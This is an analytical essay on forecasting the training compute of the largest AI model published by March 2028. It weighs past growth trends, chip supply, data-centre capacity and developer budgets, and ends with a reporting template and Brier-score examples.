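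Growth at the frontier slowed around 2018. Epoch tentatively suggests that early experiments could grow quickly because they had used far less hardware than researchers could already get. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, developers needed large dedicated clusters.

Including the Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero lowers the recent growth rate to 3.3x, because they raise the starting level. But Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, hundreds of times less than the estimate Sevilla and colleagues used. If the new figure is right, neither system was an outlier, and the 3.3x rate mostly reflects an error in the data.

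Language models started far behind the largest AI models. GPT-1, published in June 2018, took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, about 480 times less than an image-recognition model published a month earlier. Two years later, GPT-3 took 17,000 times as much compute as GPT-1, a record for all of AI. Once language models had caught up, they could outgrow the frontier only by raising it, and the growth rate for the largest ones fell to about 5x. The 9.5x rate reflects a catch-up that ended in 2020, so it is unsuitable for forecasting 2028.

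### Which rate would have predicted GPT-4?

GPT-3 appeared in May 2020 and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A forecaster who used only earlier data would have found growth of 3.2x per year for notable models and 6.9x for the running top ten. GPT-4 appeared 2.8 years later:

3 × 10²³ × 3.2^2.8 = 8 × 10²⁴

3 × 10²³ × 6.9^2.8 = 7 × 10²⁵

Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the low forecast was too low by a factor of 2.7 and the high one too high by a factor of about three. A forecaster who had used 4.7x, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, would have come within about 10% of Epoch's estimate.

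That near miss is partly due to the date of the test. At the end of February 2023, two weeks before GPT-4 came out, the largest known training run was Google's Minerva, at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Against that figure, the low forecast would have been 2.7 times too high and the high one 23 times too high. Ending a back-test on the day of a new record makes forecasts of fast growth look more accurate, just as fitting a trend to data that end on such a day makes growth look faster.

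A fairer test uses Epoch's 2024 advice to expect growth of 4x to 5x per year. The largest training run at the time was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. Applying those rates until July 2025 gives 4.5 × 10²⁶ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch published this forecast before the outcome, but it also made the estimate of Grok 4's compute.

### What the current rate consists of

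Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x per year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4x to 6x. It fitted this trend to all models that were among the five largest when they appeared. The record itself has grown more slowly. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 did 5.1 years earlier, which works out to 4.2x per year. The fitted trend is steeper because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, and the models just behind it started from a lower level. Since the question is about the record, 4.2x deserves at least as much weight as 5x.

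Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimated the growth of each factor separately for the largest models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69x per year, chip speed 1.41x and run length 1.53x. Their product is 3.6x per year, somewhat below the 4.2x Epoch measured directly, because many models lack data on one of the three factors.

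The breakdown explains why training runs have grown faster than the supercomputers that perform them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, according to Epoch AI's summary. It found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5x per year, close to the 2.4x that more and faster chips would produce together. Most of the remaining growth in training compute came from running the machines for longer.

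Run length cannot keep growing like that. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A longer run does more computing, but it has to start earlier, with older chips and older algorithms. If L is the length of the run in years and g the yearly logarithmic rate at which chips and algorithms improve, the useful compute is proportional to

L · e^(−gL),

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at 3x per year and hardware progress at 1.35x, so g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. With run length growing 1.4x per year since 2020, the largest runs would reach the limit around May 2027, although the 90% interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

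If run length stopped growing then and nothing replaced it, growth in training compute would fall from 5x to about 3.6x per year. The forecast for March 2028 would drop only from 4 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁸, because the slower rate would apply for less than a year. Over five years, the slower rate would lower the forecast by a factor of more than five.

### How many chips, and how much for a dollar

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, based on peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A Google TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s because it can perform that many times as many 8-bit operations per second. The data cover five chip designers, track sales rather than working chips, and don't subtract retired chips. The upper end of most of the 90% intervals is about twice the lower end.

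Since 2024, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x per year. In 2023 it grew about 6x, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. A fit to the longer window since 2022 gives 3.3x per year, with an interval from 2.7x to 4.1x. Epoch AI's headline presents the 3.3x as growth in "total available computing capacity", but the fit uses quarterly sales rather than the total stock of chips. The 2.5x rate is the better guide to 2027, because the 2023 surge happened when the market was just starting. Even 2.5x may be a little high, since Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, though these are not statistically significant and could reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

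Part of that growth comes from higher spending, and the rest comes from improvements in AI chips' performance per dollar, which has risen 1.49x per year since 2023, after inflation. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 gives spending growth of about 1.7x per year. This matches the growth in capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies, which has been roughly 70% a year.

The 1.49x rate comes from a short period in which performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The gain also depends on which Blackwell chip they bought. In Epoch's sales data, an H100 costs $25,000, a B200 $37,000 and a B300 $43,000. Each of the two Blackwell chips counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the B200 offers 1.7 times the H100's performance per dollar and the newer B300 only 1.5 times. Buyers pay extra for the B300 partly because it has more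 memory, which the metric doesn't measure.

In older data, the rate of improvement depends on which chips are counted. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), compared 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Performance per dollar grew 1.32x per year across all of them, 1.40x among those that AI researchers used, and 1.26x among the fastest available at each date. Over five years, these rates multiply performance per dollar by 4.0, 5.4 and 3.2. A forecaster of AI budgets should use the rate for the chips AI researchers used, since large models aren't trained on average gaming cards, but should expect the improvement to come in steps.

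H100-equivalents are also a better unit for training than for running AI agents, because running agents depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an index that includes both factors, which Epoch used to find that capacity for running agents has grown much faster than raw capacity.

### How much compute will exist

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The stock tripled that year, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new. Chips take time to install. If the delay is one quarter, the chips in operation at the end of March 2028 will be those sold by the end of 2027, and the forecaster only has to add two years of sales:

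| Assumption | Sold in 2026 | Sold in 2027 | Total by end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales grow 2x per year | 27 million | 53 million | 100 million |
| Sales grow 2.5x per year | 33 million | 83 million | 137 million |
| Stock triples each year, as in 2025 | 40 million | 120 million | 180 million |
| Sales grow 3.3x per year | 44 million | 145 million | 209 million |

In the second row, the stock grows 2.7x in 2026, close to the 2.6x that Epoch measured over the year to November. This forecast also seems affordable. If price-performance improves 1.49x per year for two years from the B200's level, 83 million H100-equivalents would cost about $550 billion. AI investment, including buildings and power, was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

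A reasonable central forecast is therefore 135 million H100-equivalents, with an 80% interval from 95 to 190 million. The interval extends further above the central forecast than below it because a surge in demand, like the one in 2023, can raise the total more than a lull lowers it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. A longer installation delay would make the upper end less likely. Assuming a delay of two quarters instead of one reduces the operating stock at the end of 2025 from 16 million to 12 million.

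### Whether the trends can coexist

If the compute used by the largest run grows 5x per year while the world's AI compute grows 2.5x, the largest run's share doubles every year. Starting from 1%, that share would reach 100% in less than seven years, since 2^6.6 is about 100.

Grok 4 provides an estimate of the actual share. An H100 performs at most 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and real runs achieve 20% to 60% of that peak. Assuming 35%, one chip performs about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. Grok 4's compute corresponds to about 167,000 H100-equivalents running for 100 days, or 2.5% of all H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2024. If that share doubled each year, it would reach 80% after five years and 100% a few months later.

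This is a problem for forecasts that extend the 5x trend to 2030, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* did conditionally. Its 3,000-fold increase would take about four-fifths of the world's AI chips for 100 days, or almost a third of them for 8.6 months. Either the largest runs will grow more slowly than 5x, or chip production will have to speed up.

A single developer reaches the limit earlier because it also has to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 11% of the operating stock, and that its compute had grown roughly 17-fold in two years. Epoch gives the example of two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute. If their compute grows a third faster than the world total, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% after five. Beyond that point, if chips keep improving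 at their recent pace, the two companies could keep growing 4x per year only if the whole industry's spending more than doubled every year.

Epoch had changed an earlier forecast after a similar check. In its 2025 projection of model counts, the first version of the median scenario had developers spending about $300 billion on hardware for the largest training run in 2030. The power needed for all the projected runs added up to an implausibly high total, so Epoch cut that figure to $200 billion and the figure in its most aggressive scenario from $2 trillion to $1 trillion. The largest run had looked feasible on its own, but everyone else's runs together take about four times as much compute.

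For early 2028, the world's chip supply is not yet the main constraint on AI compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used OpenAI's own spending forecasts to project the company's compute, which grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Reusing a 2028 forecast's growth rate for 2030 would ignore this projected slowdown.

### Building the run from its chips

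A second estimate uses the hardware available for the run instead of past growth. A model published by the end of March 2028 must finish training by around the start of that year. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch expects no site much larger until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which is too late for a 100-day run to finish in time.

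In 100 days, Colossus 2 could perform

1.5 × 10⁶ × 3 × 10²¹ = 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Running for 8.6 months would raise this to 1.2 × 10²⁸. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could nearly double either figure if the chips stayed as busy. A single site could therefore supply about 4.5 × 10²⁷ to 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers could exceed this by spreading a run over several sites, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* predicts will become more common as power becomes scarce.

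A third estimate comes from how much a developer chooses to spend on one run. OpenAI has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity for 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, and computing per watt improves by about a third each year, OpenAI will have about 20 million H100-equivalents by then and an average of about 11 million during 2027. At 35% of peak speed, those 11 million would perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the year.

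Only a small part of that goes into the final training of released models. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. If half of the 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP goes to research, and 9.6% to 22.6% of that half goes to final runs, those runs use 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

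This amount is shared among several released models, which biases the estimate for the largest one upward, but final runs use their chips more efficiently than experiments do, which biases it downward. The same method applied to 2024 gives about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or somewhat more if research took more than half of OpenAI's compute that year. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the method's result was low but within a factor of two.

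Both hardware estimates centre on roughly 10²⁸ FLOP, a quarter of the 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP that the 5x trend predicts. The larger run would need 5 million H100-equivalents for 8.6 months, or 13 million for 100 days, which is more than OpenAI's whole average fleet in 2027. A company could do it only by putting about half of its compute into one model for most of a year.

Companies don't always want a larger run, either. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI could gain more quickly from further training of a smaller model. Competition works in the opposite direction. Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x per year against OpenAI's 3x, so the largest run may come from a company with different habits. (Part of that spending growth is inflation, since the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026.)

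### Trying every defensible analysis

The 2024 table shows a few combinations of choices, but psychologists have a more systematic method. Sara Steegen and colleagues, in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016), took a published study that linked women's menstrual cycles to their religious and political views. They listed every reasonable way to prepare the data, such as different definitions of high fertility, and reran the analysis for each of more than 100 combinations. Many combinations gave no significant effect, so the published finding depended on choices that other researchers might not have made.

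*Specification Curve Analysis* (2020), by Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, describes how to display the results of such an exercise as a specification curve. The analyst plots all the estimates from lowest to highest and marks below each one the choices that produced it. If the estimates from one choice cluster at one end, that choice strongly affects the result.

Epoch's 2024 appendix contains enough fits for a small multiverse of frontier growth rates. Its columns differ in the shape of the trend, including breaks of the kinds described in the previous section, and its rows in which models count:

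| Running top ten | One line | Change of slope | Change of slope and a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3x | 3.3x | 4.4x |
| All models except the two AlphaGo systems | 5.3x | 4.2x | 4.8x |
| Language models | 10.0x | 5.0x | 6.7x |

For fits that allow the trend to change, the rate is the one after the break. The nine rates, from lowest to highest, are 3.3x, 4.2x, 4.4x, 4.8x, 5.0x, 5.3x, 5.3x, 6.7x and 10.0x, with a median of 5.0x. Starting from Grok 4, they give forecasts between 1.3 × 10²⁸ and 2.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so the highest is about 20 times the lowest.

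The choices in the grid also interact. Excluding the AlphaGo systems makes no difference when the trend is a single line, but it raises the recent rate from 3.3x to 4.2x when the slope can change. The effect is smaller if the line can also jump, because the jump accounts for most of the drop after AlphaGo. The rates for language models are at the high end of every column.

Some of these rates are more credible than others. When Epoch resampled the data, a trend with a break fitted better than a single line in at least 98% of the samples for each row, which is good reason to drop the first column. The revised AlphaGo figures are a reason to drop the rest of the first row. Four rates remain, from 4.2x to 6.7x. The 6.7x estimate is the weakest, with an interval from 3.5x to 9.3x.

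Counting similar analyses separately can also mislead. Epoch also varied the size of the running top group from 5 to 20 models and got 16 rates between 5.2x and 5.4x, so the exact cut-off hardly matters. Adding all 16 to the curve would make almost every estimate cluster around 5.3x. The estimates would appear to agree, but mostly because nearly the same analysis had been repeated. An analyst should include one of the 16 and report the others as a check.

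The more serious limitation is that all nine analyses extrapolate past growth from the same database, and none accounts for how many chips will exist. Even the lowest result, 1.3 × 10²⁸, is above the centre of both hardware estimates. A forecaster who reported only these nine results would give a wide range that was probably still too high.

### A range, with reasons for the weights

The forecaster now has three kinds of evidence and has to decide how much each should count:

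| Basis | Estimate, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Past growth in training compute, 4.2x to 5x per year | 3 × 10²⁸ | 25% |
| Data centres and developers' budgets | 1 × 10²⁸ | 50% |
| Growth from Grok 4 at the pace of chip sales, 2.5x per year | 6 × 10²⁷ | 25% |

Hardware gets half the weight because most of the machines for a run in 2027 already exist or are under construction. It would deserve much less weight in a forecast to 2032. Extrapolating past growth has a good record, including a successful forecast for 2025, but for that growth to continue, one company would have to devote an unusual share of its compute to a single run. The slow case applies if developers keep preferring smaller models with more training afterwards, or if runs stay near 100 days.

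Averaging the logarithms with these weights gives a median of 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. An 80% interval runs from 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly less than Colossus 2 could do in 100 days, to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the value on the 5x trend. Its ends are about a factor of three from the median, similar to the errors in the GPT-4 back-test, which covered almost the same length of time. The range is consistent with Epoch's 2025 projection, in which the first model above 10²⁸ FLOP appeared in 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on the scenario.

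The weights are judgements, and another forecaster could defend different ones. Giving past growth half the weight and the other two a quarter each would raise the median to 1.5 × 10²⁸. This change is small compared with the 20-fold range of the multiverse, so the choice of weights matters less here than leaving out the hardware evidence would.

### A template for reporting the forecast

A forecast is useful to others only if they can tell later whether it was right and which choice caused any error. The template below records both, using the largest run as its example:

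| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Training compute of the largest AI model published by 31 March 2028 |
| Metric | Total FLOP in pre-training and later training, excluding experiments |
| Population and part counted | All publicly announced models; the single largest |
| Source of the answer | Epoch AI's central estimate, as shown on 31 December 2028 |
| If there is no answer | Void if Epoch has no estimate for any model published after 2026 |
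| Date of forecast and data | December 2026; Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Rates and windows tried | 3.3x to 10.0x; nine fits to data up to May 2024, plus 5x since 2020 |
| Back-test | Off by about a factor of three for GPT-4 |
| Consistency check | The 5x trend would need 13 million H100-equivalents for 100 days |
| Forecast | Median 1.2 × 10²⁸; 80% interval 4 × 10²⁷ to 4 × 10²⁸ |
| Probabilities | 95% above 3 × 10²⁷; 58% above 10²⁸; 16% above 3 × 10²⁸ |
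| Reasons to revise | A run across several large sites; a delay at Hyperion; an estimate for a newer model |

The date for reading the answer matters because estimates change. The compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero fell by a factor of hundreds, years after the model's release, and a forecaster should not win or lose because of which version of the database someone checks. The nine-month wait gives Epoch time to estimate models that appeared just before the deadline. The rule for a missing answer matters because, if companies stop disclosing anything about their largest models, Grok 4 could still head the list in 2028 long after developers had surpassed it.

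Probabilities for fixed thresholds are easy to score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose the largest run turns out to be 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which passes only the first threshold. The forecast's probabilities of 95%, 58% and 16% would then score (0.95 − 1)² = 0.003, 0.58² = 0.336 and 0.16² = 0.026, an average of 0.12. A forecaster who trusted the 5x trend and gave 99%, 95% and 70% would average 0.46. If the largest run were instead 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which passes all three thresholds, the first forecast would average 0.29 and the 5x forecast 0.03.

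One outcome can't show which forecaster has the better method, and the three thresholds are not independent tests, since a single large run crosses all of them. Forecasters who want to learn from their scores need many questions, preferably with different metrics and dates. They should also keep the old forecast when they publish a new one. Otherwise only the latest version remains, and it will look accurate because it was made just before the outcome was known.
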